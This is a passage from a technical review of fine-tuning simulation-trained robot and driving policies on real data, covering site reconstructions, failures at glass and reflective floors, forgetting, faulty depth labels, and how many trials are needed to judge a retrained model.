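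For a polished floor, this method has an advantage over a scanned model of the room because each photograph shows the lamp's reflection where it appears from that position. The reflection therefore shifts correctly as the policy moves. But the view changes in jumps of 20 centimetres and quarter turns, so it lacks the smooth image motion that a policy based on optical flow would need.

### Retraining in a reconstruction of the real site

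Researchers can instead turn photographs into a 3D copy of the site in which the policy can move freely. For *EmbodiedSplat*, Chhablani, Ye and colleagues (2025) recorded rooms at a university with a hand-held iPhone for 20 to 30 minutes each. They used Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered views match the photographs. Software then turned the cloud into a mesh, a surface made of small flat pieces. For comparison, they also used a mesh produced directly by Polycam, the phone app that made the recordings.

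The researchers loaded each mesh into a simulator and fine-tuned policies there for 20 million steps, compared with at least 600 million in the original training. They trained all layers but set the encoder's learning rate to about a quarter of that of the other layers, as a compromise between freezing it and training it at the full rate. A wheeled robot then tried to reach 10 goals in one real lounge.

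| Earlier training | Zero-shot | Retrained in Polycam mesh | Retrained in splatting mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans of real homes | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Synthetic homes | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| None | not applicable | 50% | 10% |

The best gains were 20 percentage points (from 50% to 70%) and 40 percentage points (from 10% to 50%). With only 10 runs per policy, the first could easily be luck, and chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the second in about one in seven comparisons. But all four policies improved after fine-tuning, so luck is less likely to explain the whole pattern. In the last row, a policy trained only in a copy of this one lounge did as well as the policy trained on 800 scans of other homes.

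*Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports a similar gain for a four-legged robot in a narrow corridor and a cluttered office. The robot succeeded in 10 of 20 runs before fine-tuning by reinforcement learning and in 14 of 20 after. If fine-tuning had no effect, a gap this large would still appear by chance in about one in three comparisons.

The gains in *EmbodiedSplat* came from training on images derived from real ones, but with simulated robot motion and collisions. Such training can teach a policy what the lounge looks like and where its furniture stands, but not how the robot's wheels slip or how long its motors take to respond.

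The reconstruction can also be wrong where the floor is shiny, because a mesh with fixed colours stores reflections as part of the floor's colour. If the phone's depth sensor misses a clean pane of glass, the mesh may have a hole in the wall. Fine-tuning in that reconstruction would then repeat the drone simulator's error and let the policy practise driving through glass. Someone checking the mesh can close the hole by hand, which corrects collisions but not reflections.

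*One Scan is Enough* (2026) describes a newer attempt to automate the process by turning a single scan into navigation exercises with spoken-style instructions, without anyone demonstrating the routes.

### Retraining models for the road

Developers of road models also use reconstructions, because a model can't safely learn from its own mistakes in traffic. *OPTED* (2026) runs pre-trained driving models in reconstructions of recorded motorway and city drives. One of these models had been trained on both real recordings and CARLA. A teacher that doesn't need rendered images supplies the correct path from wherever the model ends up, and training changes only the planning layers. In simulated tests, this method did about as well as reinforcement learning while using a fraction of the resources.

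Retraining does not always improve closed-loop driving. *LaWanle* tested several fine-tuned versions of a driving model on 57 simulated turns. None was measurably better than the control, and each left the road on 6 to 11 turns, while the control left it on one. One version had learned to recover when the software pushed the car off course, but this did not help it on turns it drove by itself.

*X-World 1.6* (2026) replaces the reconstruction with a video model that generates the next camera images in response to the policy's actions. A run starts from a real recording made shortly before a failure, so the policy gets another chance to avoid the failure. The developers' own road testers noticed better driving after this training, but the paper gives no figures for it.

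*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* gives the clearest before-and-after measurement for a simulation-trained road model. Fine-tuning a CARLA-trained model on real frames from the target city reduced the average distance between its planned path and the human driver's from 8.0 to 1.4 metres. That is a large recovery, but it was measured in an open-loop test, where the model does not control the car. The study also tested a different model in a real car. That model completed every trip before fine-tuning but left its lane afterwards.

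No one appears to have published a test in which a simulation-trained model fails on a real road, is retrained on real data and then drives the same road again. Carmakers may well have run such tests without publishing them.

### Does retraining repair failures at glass and mirrors?

The published studies measure either how a robot fails or how it performs after retraining, but not both. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* tested five policies for robot arms, which succeeded in 61 to 73% of trials without mirrors. On a mirrored tabletop, one policy's success rate fell from 66.7% to 4.2%, and the least affected policy's fell from 65.0% to 47.5%. The policies were not retrained, so we don't know how much of the loss training on scenes with mirrors would have recovered.

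*Intention-Net* (2017) describes a robot that had learned from real images, including some of a glass door. Using a single webcam, it later slowed to a stop in front of a different glass door that was missing from its training data and its map. But the experiment didn't include a version trained without images of the first door, so the robot might have stopped even without them.

Kang and colleagues' drone, trained on no real glass, hit a glass door, while this robot had trained on one glass door and stopped at another. This is weak evidence that a few real examples of glass can teach a policy to stop, because the two machines differed in nearly everything else, including how they were trained.

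No published experiment appears to have tested the same driving policy near glass, a mirror or a polished floor both before and after training it on real examples of that surface. The small drone would suit such a test because it can hit a door without damage. Researchers could use it to collect an hour of data around several glass doors, retrain its policy with and without that data, and compare its flights near glass doors that were not in the training data.

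## What does retraining leave unrepaired, and what can it make worse?

Retraining on real data can repair only faults in what a model has learned. It can't widen a camera's view or speed up a slow computer, and it can damage skills the model had before. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* measures these limits on recorded driving, in the CARLA simulator and on a full-size electric van. The University of Wisconsin-Madison researchers took the position of a team that already owns a vehicle and wants to run a published driving model on it.

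### Missing information, late outputs and unfamiliar scenes

The study divides a model's loss of performance on a new vehicle into three gaps, according to what would repair each. In a sensing gap, the sensors don't capture something the decision depends on, so the vehicle needs another sensor or a less demanding model. In a latency gap, the model's output arrives too late, so the vehicle needs a faster computer or a controller that can handle old plans. In a distribution gap, the only kind that more data can close, the sensors and timing are adequate, but the streets, light or local driving style differ from the training data.

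The argument about missing information is short. Suppose a model expects a wide picture and the vehicle's camera delivers only the middle of it. Any policy that works with the narrow picture would work equally well with the wide one, because software could crop the wide picture first. The best policy for the wide picture is therefore at least as good as the best policy for the narrow one:

$$R^*(S') \ge R^*(S)$$

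*S* is the set of sensors the model expects, and *S*′ is the set on the vehicle. For either set, *R*\* is the lowest risk (the expected loss from collisions and other errors) that any policy using those sensors can reach. A policy fine-tuned on recordings from *S*′ still acts on input from *S*′, so its risk can't fall below *R*\*(*S*′), however many recordings the team collects.

This limit applies to the best possible policy. A real model may fall far short of that policy and still improve a lot with more data. A network can also infer some of what the sensors leave out, such as depth from a single image, but it can't infer that a car is approaching from outside the image.

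The cropping experiment with ReCogDrive tests how well training data can make up for a narrower view. On turns, the researchers measured the distance between the model's planned position two seconds ahead and the human driver's position at that time. The table shows how much larger this error was with cropped pictures than with full ones, before and after fine-tuning, and includes a more severe crop.

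| Width and height kept | Encoder during fine-tuning | Extra error before | Extra error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Frozen | 22 cm | 5.6 cm |
| 60% | Trained (two runs) | 22 cm | 2.2 and 2.6 cm |
| 30% | Frozen | 37 cm | 13.3 cm |
| 30% | Trained | 37 cm | 9.0 cm |

Even with the encoder trained, the severe crop left an error too large to be due to chance. The pattern isn't perfectly regular, since a milder crop that kept 75% of the width and height left an error of 4.1 centimetres.

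The frozen encoder probably did worse because cropping changed the scale. The software enlarged each cropped picture to the original size, so cropping to 60% made everything look two-thirds larger than in training. A frozen encoder keeps producing features suited to the old scale.

The researchers used the van to test how LTF, a camera-only relative of the driving network TransFuser, performs with missing views. LTF uses one front and two side cameras. With the side views blacked out, its plans on a hand-driven trip were hardly worse. Their median distance from the driven path in the turn rose from 0.73 to 0.77 metres. But when LTF drove the van without the side views, it drifted out of its lane within 50 metres on both trips. With all three views, it completed all five trips. The researchers did not fine-tune LTF for the missing views, so the test doesn't show how much training on such data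 could have helped.

The latency experiments were run in simulation. SimLingo, a driving model that needs about 0.6 seconds per plan, drove every route in one CARLA town without a collision. The researchers then imposed a deadline of half a second and repeated the previous command whenever a plan was late. SimLingo collided on 80% of the routes. In another test, they froze the camera images for up to three seconds at a time but let the model and controller use the car's current speed and position. SimLingo had no collisions, so the outdated commands caused far more collisions than the outdated images.

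Fine-tuning doesn't shorten these delays. TransFuser took 0.18% longer per frame afterwards. ReCogDrive took 13% longer, because its LoRA corrections stayed separate from the original weights and added computation.

On the van, LTF completed all its trips with an extra delay of up to one second but failed both trips with an extra delay of two seconds. The two models with the highest benchmark scores exceeded the study's limit of 1.2 seconds from camera image to finished plan, and neither completed any of its five trips. One of them, ReCogDrive, exceeded the limit by only 4 milliseconds, so something else must have caused its failures.

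For the distribution gap, the study borrows a bound from the theory of learning across domains. With α again as the weight on simulated data, it reads

$$R_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi) \le R_{\text{real}}(\pi^*) + \varepsilon_{\text{est}} + 2\alpha\left(\tfrac12 d + \lambda\right)$$

The trained policy is π̂, and π\* is the best policy for real data. The distance *d* measures how easily models of this type can tell simulated inputs from real ones, λ is the lowest combined error that a single policy can reach on both, and ε_est is the error from having a limited number of examples. A low α makes ε_est large when there are few real recordings. With more recordings, the team can lower α safely, and the last term shrinks even though the simulator is no more realistic. The study uses this bound as an analogy, since the original theory doesn't cover a vehicle whose actions change what it sees next.

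### When can data reveal a pane of glass?

The same reasoning applies to glass, mirrors and polished floors, though the researchers did not test them. If a frame, handle or smear in the camera image shows where a pane is, recordings of vehicles stopping there can teach the policy to use those signs. The drone whose hour of real flight included no glass doors may have had this kind of gap in its training data.

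If a clean pane and an open doorway produce the same pixels, however, the policy must give the same command for both. Suppose that one in ten such views contains glass, that hitting it costs 50 and that stopping needlessly costs 1. Driving on then costs 0.1 × 50 = 5 on average, and stopping costs 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Recordings can teach the policy that stopping is the better guess. But the robot will then stop at nine open doorways for every glass door, and more recordings won't change that. (The numbers are invented.)

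The robot needs different information to do better. An ultrasonic sensor could help because its pulses bounce off glass, and a second camera might catch a reflection that the first misses. Sometimes earlier frames are enough. A lamp's reflection and a white carton may look alike in a single frame but move differently across several, so a policy that receives only one frame may lack information that the camera captured.

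Bright light can also destroy information before any software runs. In one recording from the van's own front camera, which had a fixed exposure, more than half of the picture was saturated to white in 97% of the frames the researchers checked. If the edge of a pane or a floor lies inside a saturated area, retraining on those frames cannot recover it.

### What 20,000 real frames changed, and what 1,000 made worse

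The clearest results on a simulation-trained model come from the study's two versions of TransFuser, one trained in CARLA and the other on real recordings. On real frames from four cities, the CARLA version overreacted to darkening and compression and was also less steady. Each model makes a new plan every half second. After correction for the car's own movement, the CARLA version's successive plans disagreed 8.6 to 10.3 times as much as the other version's.

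The researchers then trained the CARLA version to copy human drivers on 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 frames from the target city. Training on 20,000 frames greatly reduced the error in the model's planned path and removed 75% of the difference in steadiness.

Sensitivity to image quality, by contrast, increased. After fine-tuning on 1,000 frames, the model reacted 2.4 times as strongly to darkened frames as it had before, and 3.4 times as strongly to compressed ones. Both reactions were still above their original level after 20,000 frames. A small set of recordings can therefore improve a model's plans on ordinary images while making those plans more sensitive to poor image quality. If the parcel robot's engineers fine-tuned its model on only a short daytime session, its evening runs might get worse.

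Training the last layer first did not prevent this. After 1,000 frames, the model reacted 2.0 times as strongly to darkening and 1.6 times as strongly to compression as it did after ordinary fine-tuning.

These results may be specific to TransFuser. The researchers made the same comparison with two versions of UniAD, another driving network, and found that the CARLA version was only 1.13 times as unsteady as the real-data version. They could not measure UniAD's sensitivity to darkening or compression because its output varied too much when they repeated the same input. ReCogDrive's sensitivity fell at every stage of fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning on 1,000 frames its error on turns was 15% larger than before.

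### Does the retrained model still use its camera?

After retraining on 20,000 frames, ReCogDrive reacted to darkening and compression about a third as strongly as it had originally. The weaker reactions could mean that the model is more robust or that it relies less on its camera, since a model that didn't use its camera wouldn't react to darkness either.

The researchers therefore replaced every image with plain grey and measured how far the plan moved. A model that relies heavily on the image should change its plan a lot. After retraining on 1,000 frames, the plan moved 71% as far as the original model's, falling to 53% after 5,000 frames and 47% after 20,000. The researchers estimated that chance differences between training runs and cities could account for values down to about 71%. The 1,000-frame result is at that limit, but the other two are well below it, so part of the apparent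 robustness came from using the image less.

A model can produce plausible plans without using images, because a car usually continues much as it was moving a moment ago. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, a simple network that received the car's own state but no images scored 65.5 out of 100, compared with 90.4 for ReCogDrive. Training a model to copy human drivers may encourage this shortcut, because continuing as before is correct in most frames, even though it is wrong at a glass door.

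### A model that improved on recordings and then left its lane

Before any fine-tuning, LTF completed all five trips on a 143-metre stretch of access road, which runs straight for about 65 metres and then turns right. The van drove at up to 4 metres per second, with a safety driver ready to take over.

The researchers fine-tuned LTF on 2,667 samples from three hand-driven trips in the same area and tested it on recordings from a fourth trip, which included streets the first three did not cover. The average distance between planned and driven paths fell from 1.12 metres to between 0.84 and 0.88 metres across three training runs. The model's reactions to darkening and compression fell by about a third, while its reaction to a grey picture stayed at 99% of its original strength. The new version was at least as good as the old one by every offline measure.

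It then failed both its trips. Each time, the van drifted steadily to the right on the straight, and the safety driver took over as it entered the turn. The driver did not know which version was in control.

The study doesn't identify the cause. A careful driver's recordings may contain too few examples of returning to the middle of the lane. A model can also have a lower average error and still pull slightly but constantly to one side, because the effect of that pull adds up only when the model steers. Fine-tuning the model only on the path, which the researchers did because the recordings had no labels for other road users or the map, may have contributed too.

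The evidence comes from one van on one short route. If both versions were equally reliable, the retrained version would have both of the two failures in seven trips by chance about once in 21 cases. LTF was also trained on real recordings from the start, so the test doesn't show how the same procedure would affect a model trained in simulation. The researchers note that all their other closed-loop evidence comes from simulation.

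### Forgetting earlier skills

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses in other situations, so a model can lose skills that the new recordings don't exercise. *Robust Synthetic-to-Real Transfer for Stereo Matching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows how severe this loss can be. The researchers studied a network that estimates depth by matching images from two side-by-side cameras. It had trained only on synthetic images, and they fine-tuned it on Booster, a set of real indoor scenes with many transparent and mirrored surfaces.

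The table shows the share of pixels with large errors. The last column gives the results of fine-tuning only on pixels where the original network was already within 3 pixels of the right match.

| Test images | Synthetic training only | Fine-tuned on all Booster labels | Fine-tuned where nearly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 19.5% | 12.9% | 14.1% |
| KITTI 2012, roads | 5.1% | 52.3% | 4.8% |
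| KITTI 2015, roads | 6.0% | 55.4% | 7.5% |
| Middlebury, indoors | 7.1% | 19.8% | 7.3% |
| ETH3D, indoors and outdoors | 3.6% | 93.3% | 18.4% |

Fine-tuning on all the labels reduced errors on Booster by a third but ruined the network's performance on roads. Zhang and colleagues give two causes. Where the original network was badly wrong, it had to learn something new, with too few familiar examples to preserve what it had learned before. It also learned tiny details of the new labels where it had been nearly right, and those details didn't carry over to other scenes.

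Fine-tuning the network only on the pixels it had got wrong raised its errors on roads above 90%, and even its errors on Booster rose to 30%. If engineers retrained the parcel robot only on recordings of its failures, such as glass doors and lamp reflections, they could spoil its driving everywhere else. Adding the original network's own predictions as extra labels prevented most of the damage in this experiment, with errors of 14.3% on Booster and 7.1 to 10.7% on roads. The Booster scores cover whole pictures, however, so they don't show how much the network improved on glass itself.

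More recent driving models start from large networks already trained on a wide range of images and text. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what such models forget when developers fine-tune them for driving. They showed each model 1,000 pictures of rare road scenes and asked it to name the objects a driver should notice. The fine-tuned models scored between about 30% and 74% as high as the general models they came from. In one case, the fine-tuned ReCogDrive planned an unsafe path because it overlooked obstacles, such as kerbs and rocks, that the original network had recognised.

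LoRA, a common precaution against forgetting, preserved almost the same share of the original score as full fine-tuning when the two were compared on one network (64.6% against 64.3%). It also lowered the score on questions about traffic from 28.7 to 22.3, while full fine-tuning raised it to 35.4. An alternative by Mao and colleagues leaves the original network unchanged and selects small add-on modules to suit each scene. It preserved 79.0% of the original score and raised the traffic score to 41.0.

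Another language model graded all these answers. A driving model that has learned to answer briefly might name fewer objects even if it can still detect them, so the scores may overstate the loss. The scores also measure knowledge learned from general images rather than skills learned in a driving simulator.

Longer training can also make driving worse. *MindDrive* (2025) reports that a model trained by trial and error did best in closed-loop tests after two rounds. With further rounds, its success rate fell from 55.1% to 45.1%, which the paper attributes to forgetting. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a whole planner retrained with reinforcement learning avoided collisions very well but became too cautious to make good progress. The paper's alternative method reduced the number of forgotten cases by 41% compared with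 that retraining.

### Labels that are wrong on glass

Retraining on more real data can also make a model worse if the sensor readings used as labels are wrong. Suppose a glass door is 2 metres from the robot and a shelf behind it is 5 metres away. A depth camera measures through the glass and records 5 metres. If engineers train a depth network on this reading, the correct estimate of 2 metres receives a squared error of 9 and the wrong estimate of 5 metres receives none, so more recordings of the door with the same error reinforce the mistake.

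Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *OptiGeo* that the sensors used to label real training data often record the background's depth for glass or miss a transparent object, and that the resulting values look valid. Filters that remove missing or extreme readings therefore leave many of these errors in place.

Which labels are wrong depends on the sensor and the surface. *3DRef* (2024), a collection of indoor laser scans, includes false points from reflections and points from objects behind glass. To label the laser points, its researchers built a 3D model of each scene and marked the glass and mirrors in it. But in *Indoor Obstacle Discovery on Reflective Ground via Monocular Camera* (2024), a simple laser scanner measured a shiny floor correctly from every angle tested, while on the same kind of floor one depth camera left holes and another gave completely wrong distances. A flooded road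 is harder, since Malone and colleagues' scanner often received no return from the water. *When Depth Lies* (2026), which describes similar errors on transparent objects, cautions that its findings don't make depth sensors unreliable in general.

Synthetic images avoid the problem because the software that renders them records where each surface is. *Depth Anything V2* (2024), which introduced the depth network that Finke and colleagues later fine-tuned for their robot, gives this as one reason for preferring synthetic labels to real ones.

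Correct synthetic labels haven't solved the problem of real mirrors, though. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) tested versions of Depth Anything V2 and its successor on photographs of mirrors and checked their output against planes that people had placed by hand. Depending on the version, the networks put the nearest surface behind the mirror in 28 to 57% of the pictures.

Liu and colleagues combine the two kinds of data. They train a large "teacher" network on synthetic scenes only, then use it to correct the labels of real pictures. The teacher estimates relative depth, so its output *T* has no fixed scale. The software finds the scale *a* and offset *b* that bring it closest to the sensor's depth *S*:

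$$(a,b) = \arg\min_{a,b}\sum_{p\in\Omega}\big(a\,T_p + b - S_p\big)^2$$

The set Ω at first contains every pixel *p* with a valid reading. The software then discards the pixels where the teacher's output and the sensor's reading differ most, which often lie on glass or reflections, and repeats the calculation with the rest. The corrected label for the whole picture is *aT* + *b*. In the example, the walls and floor would set the scale, and the door's distance of 2 metres would come from the teacher.

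This works only if the teacher recognises the glass and most of the sensor's readings are right. If a clean pane fills nearly the whole picture, many wrong readings will be kept and will distort the scale. The teacher may also handle glass doors less well than drinking glasses, because the rendered scenes made specifically for transparent objects contain cups and wineglasses on tables.

An older method replaces the labels without a synthetic teacher. *Learning Depth Estimation for Transparent and Mirror Surfaces* (2023) describes software that paints over each glass or mirrored surface in a single colour. A depth network then estimates the surface's depth as if it were opaque, and that estimate becomes the label for the original picture. A person or another program must first find and outline each surface.

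Recordings of a person's driving don't have this fault. A driver who notices the glass door stops in front of it, so the recorded command is right whatever the depth camera measured. Wrong depth labels matter most when engineers retrain a depth or flow network, or when they build a virtual copy of a site from sensor readings.

The same errors can also occur in the test data. *Mirror3D* (2021) found that tests of depth estimation usually ignored mirrors or compared the estimates with incorrect sensor readings. If the sensor wrongly recorded the glass door at 5 metres, a network that correctly places it at 2 metres loses points, while one that repeats the sensor's error gets a perfect score there.

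## How can one tell whether a retrained model is ready to drive?

Even with correct labels, no single test can show that a retrained model is ready to drive. Engineers usually start with cheap tests that cover many situations and end with expensive ones that cover few. A model can pass one test and fail the next because each leaves out something the next one includes.

### What each kind of test can show

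| Test | Source of the images | Control of the motion | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | Real camera | The person who drove | Whether errors build up when the model steers |
| General simulator | Rendering of invented scenes | The model, on simulated wheels | How the model copes with this site and this camera |
| Reconstruction of the site | Rendering of a copy of the site | The model, on simulated wheels | Effects missing from the copy, such as moving reflections |
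| Supervised real drives | Real camera | The model, with a person ready to take over | Conditions that did not occur on the test days |

Engineers can run thousands of frames from recorded drives through the old and new models overnight to find out whether the new one has become worse in dim light. The frames should come from drives not used in the retraining, and those showing glass or polished floor should be scored separately. But the model does not steer in such a test, and one fine-tuned model planned better on recordings and then left its lane on both of its real trips. Lambertenghi and colleagues also cite studies in which tests on recordings and tests with the model driving identified different inputs as causes of failure. They accept recordings as evidence about perception but not, on their own, about driving.

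The model steers in a simulator, and testing it there is a good way to expose faults that do not depend on appearance. In *Physical AI for Intralogistics*, Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues (2026) tested policies for a warehouse robot, the iw.hub, in a digital copy of its maker's test hall. No policy reached a distant goal behind an obstruction, because none could plan a route that long. The researchers then added a route planner to the real robot, and the one policy they ran with it reached the hidden goal in every trial.

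A reconstruction may fix reflections to the floor, so a successful run there is weak evidence of how the model will drive on polished linoleum. The reconstruction can also get the motion wrong without changing the success rate. The iw.hub's successful runs across an empty floor took about 8 to 10 seconds in the reconstruction and 27 to 41 seconds in the real hall.

Supervised drives test the model with the real floor, lamps and motors, but when a supervisor takes over to prevent a crash, no one learns whether the model would have recovered. The iw.hub also has a laser scanner that stops it when something comes too close. On a course with stationary obstacles, the most successful policy triggered this scanner 4.4 times per trial, so its success rate depends on both the policy and the scanner. The scanner might not react to clean glass.

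The parcel robot could also drive on its real polished floor while software draws a carton into the camera image, so hitting the carton would do no damage. The lamps' reflections would be real, but the carton would have no reflection unless the software drew one.

### How the reality gap distorts a verdict

False confidence and false alarms can occur in the same simulator and cancel each other in the average. Suppose the parcel robot meets the same 100 situations in a simulated corridor and in the real one. It fails in 20 of them in reality and in 18 in the simulator, but only 8 situations defeat it in both. The success rates are 80% and 82%, which looks like excellent agreement. Yet the simulator missed 12 of the 20 real failures, and 10 of its 18 failures do not happen on the real floor. Engineers who retrain the model on those 10 are teaching it to handle flaws in the simulator. (The numbers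 are invented.)

Similar overall success rates, such as those Chhablani and colleagues report for their reconstructed lounge, can't rule this out, so engineers have to compare the two results situation by situation. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that the same test can have different outcomes in one simulator, so engineers also need to repeat each simulated run. They add that different simulators can give conflicting results for the same driver-assistance system.

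Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, only 34 measure safety outcomes. Of these, 26 report collision rates and 8 report pass-or-fail results or takeovers. More studies compare sensor data or perception scores (107) or paths, speeds and other driving behaviour (96). Sixteen contain no substantive evaluation.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a retrained robot completes 16 of 20 real runs. Its true success rate, the share it would complete in a very long series of such runs, may not be 80%. The exact 95% interval for that rate extends from about 56% to 94%. At the lower rate, a robot would complete 16 or more of 20 runs only 2.5% of the time, and at the higher rate, it would complete 16 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The retrained robot may therefore fail in as many as about 44% of its runs or as few as about 6%.

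A short perfect record is also weak evidence. A robot with a true success rate *p* completes five runs in a row with probability *p*⁵, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.55. Five successes in five runs are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a robot that fails 45% of the time.

To show that the failure rate is below *f* at 95% confidence, a robot needs *n* runs without a failure, where

$$(1-f)^n \le 0.05$$

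To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate *f* is below 5%, the robot needs to complete 59 runs without a failure. A robot that fails on 5% of runs has a 4.8% chance of doing this, compared with 5.1% for 58 runs. If the robot fails once, the requirement rises to 93 runs. A 5% failure rate may still be too high, since a robot that delivers 40 parcels a day would fail about twice a day. Lowering the limit to 1% raises the requirement to 299 runs without a failure.

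Engineers should fix the number of runs in advance. If they restart the count after every failure, a robot that fails 5% of the time will eventually complete 59 runs in a row by luck. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble later use. Sixty runs down one corridor on one afternoon mostly take place under the same lamps and sunlight, so they provide much less information than sixty runs over several weeks.

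The published result for COMPASS, NVIDIA's method for training navigation policies, rests on only a few runs. COMPASS freezes X-Mobility, the policy from NVIDIA's warehouse simulations, and uses reinforcement learning in simulation to train a correction that it adds to each command:

$$a_t = a_t^{\text{base}} + a_t^{\text{res}}$$

The same base policy can drive robots with different bodies. In May 2026, NVIDIA reported "around 80% success across 20 real-world navigation trials", without using any real robot data in training. That is about 16 successes in 20 trials, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

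The 20 trials also combine wheeled robots and humanoids, and NVIDIA does not give the split. If each type made ten runs, the same total could mean ten successes for the wheeled robots and six for the humanoids, and six in ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 26%. The announcement doesn't describe the floors or the lighting.

The simulated results are far more precise, because chance shifts a success rate measured over 640 trials by only about three percentage points either way. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, ran that many simulated trials for each of four robots in each of four environments. One policy shared by all the robots succeeded in 66 to 96% of trials, depending on the robot and the environment. That early version of the paper included no real-world tests, and the 20 real trials run later are too few to show whether the robots do better or worse outside the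 simulator.

Small samples are an even bigger problem when engineers compare two versions of a model. If the old version completes 16 of 20 runs and the retrained one completes 19, the retrained one may be no better, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much in about one in three such comparisons.

### What an average can hide

Abi Hana and colleagues at NVIDIA and Idealworks, which makes the iw.hub, ran a larger test of COMPASS, with about 30 real trials per scenario. They compared the model as NVIDIA originally trained it with two versions retrained for the site. One learned from simulated frames of the digital copy. The other learned from the same frames plus a copy of each one, which NVIDIA's Cosmos video model had re-rendered to look real. Neither retrained version used real recordings, so the results don't show the effect of retraining on real data, but they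 are very useful for judging the tests themselves. The table gives the share of successful runs for each scenario, first in a replica within the digital copy and then in the real hall.

| Scenario | Original, replica / real | Retrained on simulated frames, replica / real | Retrained with re-rendered frames, replica / real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty floor | 90.3% / 100% | 93.0% / 100% | 92.0% / 100% |
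| Narrow aisles | 87.7% / 83.3% | 99.7% / 96.8% | 98.7% / 100% |
| Stationary obstacles | 51.3% / 6.7% | 72.0% / 54.8% | 71.0% / 83.3% |
| Moving robots | not run / 71.4% | not run / 80.0% | not run / 83.3% |

The original policy succeeded in an average of 65.3% of runs across the four real scenarios. It succeeded in every run on the empty floor but in only 6.7% of runs among stationary obstacles. Idealworks' existing navigation system, which uses laser scanners and a map, completed every trial on the same courses, so the obstacles left a passable route.

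In tests with stationary obstacles, the original policy scored lowest in the replica, as it did in reality. But the replica tests did not separate the two retrained policies, which scored 72% and 71% there and 54.8% and 83.3% in reality. Chance alone would produce a real-world gap that wide in about one in 40 comparisons. Abi Hana and colleagues warn against comparing the simulated and real percentages directly, because they could reproduce the positions of objects only roughly and they varied conditions more widely in the replica. They attribute the real-world gap to the re-rendered images, which is plausible, but adding those images also doubled the number of training frames.

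A success rate also doesn't distinguish between types of failure. In the trials with stationary obstacles, the policy retrained only on simulated frames never hit anything, so all its failures were timeouts. The policy retrained with re-rendered frames reached the goal more often but had 0.24 collisions per trial. For a heavy warehouse robot, a policy that gets stuck may be preferable to one that arrives more often but sometimes crashes.

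Some of the published figures conflict. The researchers state that a collision ends a trial as a failure. Unless they counted several contacts in one crash, 0.24 collisions per trial would therefore limit the success rate to 76%, below the reported 83.3%. The original policy's travel times among moving robots imply a success rate of about 93%, not the reported 71.4%. Neither conflict affects the very low result among stationary obstacles.

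An average can even rise while the model gets worse on the surface that matters. Suppose engineers test the parcel robot in 100 runs, 90 on carpet and 10 on polished linoleum:

| | Carpet | Polished floor | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 81 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 86% |
| After retraining | 88 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 89% |

Overall success in the test rises by three percentage points, although success on the polished floor falls from 50% to 10%. If 40% of the trips in the real building cross polished floor, the expected success rate there is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74% before retraining and 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 10% = 63% afterwards, so the retrained robot would do worse at work despite its better test result. Engineers therefore need to measure success on each surface separately and set a minimum for each. Requiring 59 runs without a failure on the polished floor would catch this fault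 almost at once, but if the 59 runs were spread over all surfaces, only six might be on that floor.

### A test that isolates the surface

To find out whether retraining has repaired failures on shiny floors, engineers have to change the shine and keep everything else the same. They could lay removable panels along a fixed route, with the same printed pattern under either a matte or a glossy film, and mark each obstacle's position with tape. The two films may differ in grip, so they should measure the robot's braking distance on both. To test changing light, they can program a dimmer to repeat the same sequence in each run.

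With two floors, two kinds of light and two versions of the model, there are eight combinations. Here are invented results for 60 runs of each:

| Floor and light | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Matte, fixed light | 57 (95%) | 54 (90%) |
| Matte, changing light | 51 (85%) | 51 (85%) |
| Glossy, fixed light | 30 (50%) | 48 (80%) |
| Glossy, changing light | 18 (30%) | 42 (70%) |

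In fixed light, the glossy film lowered the old model's success rate by 45 percentage points and the retrained model's by 10. In changing light, retraining reduced the drop from 55 points to 15. The success rates themselves also matter, because the drop would shrink if the retrained model simply got worse on the matte floor.

The order of the runs can bias the result. If the old model drives in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, daylight and battery charge differ between them. The engineers should run the two models in random order, and the robot's supervisor should not know which one is driving. The test route must also be absent from the retraining data, or the new model may succeed because it was trained on that route.

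In some runs, the engineers should put a white carton where a lamp's reflection usually appears, to check that the new model has not learned to ignore bright patches. They could also test a third model, retrained for just as long but only on recordings from matte floors. If it improves as much as the new model on the glossy film, the improvement came from the extra training rather than the glossy examples.

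The engineers repeat the old condition, a matte floor in fixed light, to catch lost skills. Here success fell from 95% to 90%, but two equally good models would differ by at least three successes in about half of such comparisons. The engineers would need about 435 runs per version for a four-in-five chance of detecting a real five-point drop. At three minutes a run, testing both versions would take nearly two days of continuous driving. They could do most of these runs in a simulated reconstruction of the site, since simulators render a matte floor under steady lamps best. A model retrained on real images might still lose points there because it now handles rendered images less well, so the engineers would need to check any drop on the real floor.
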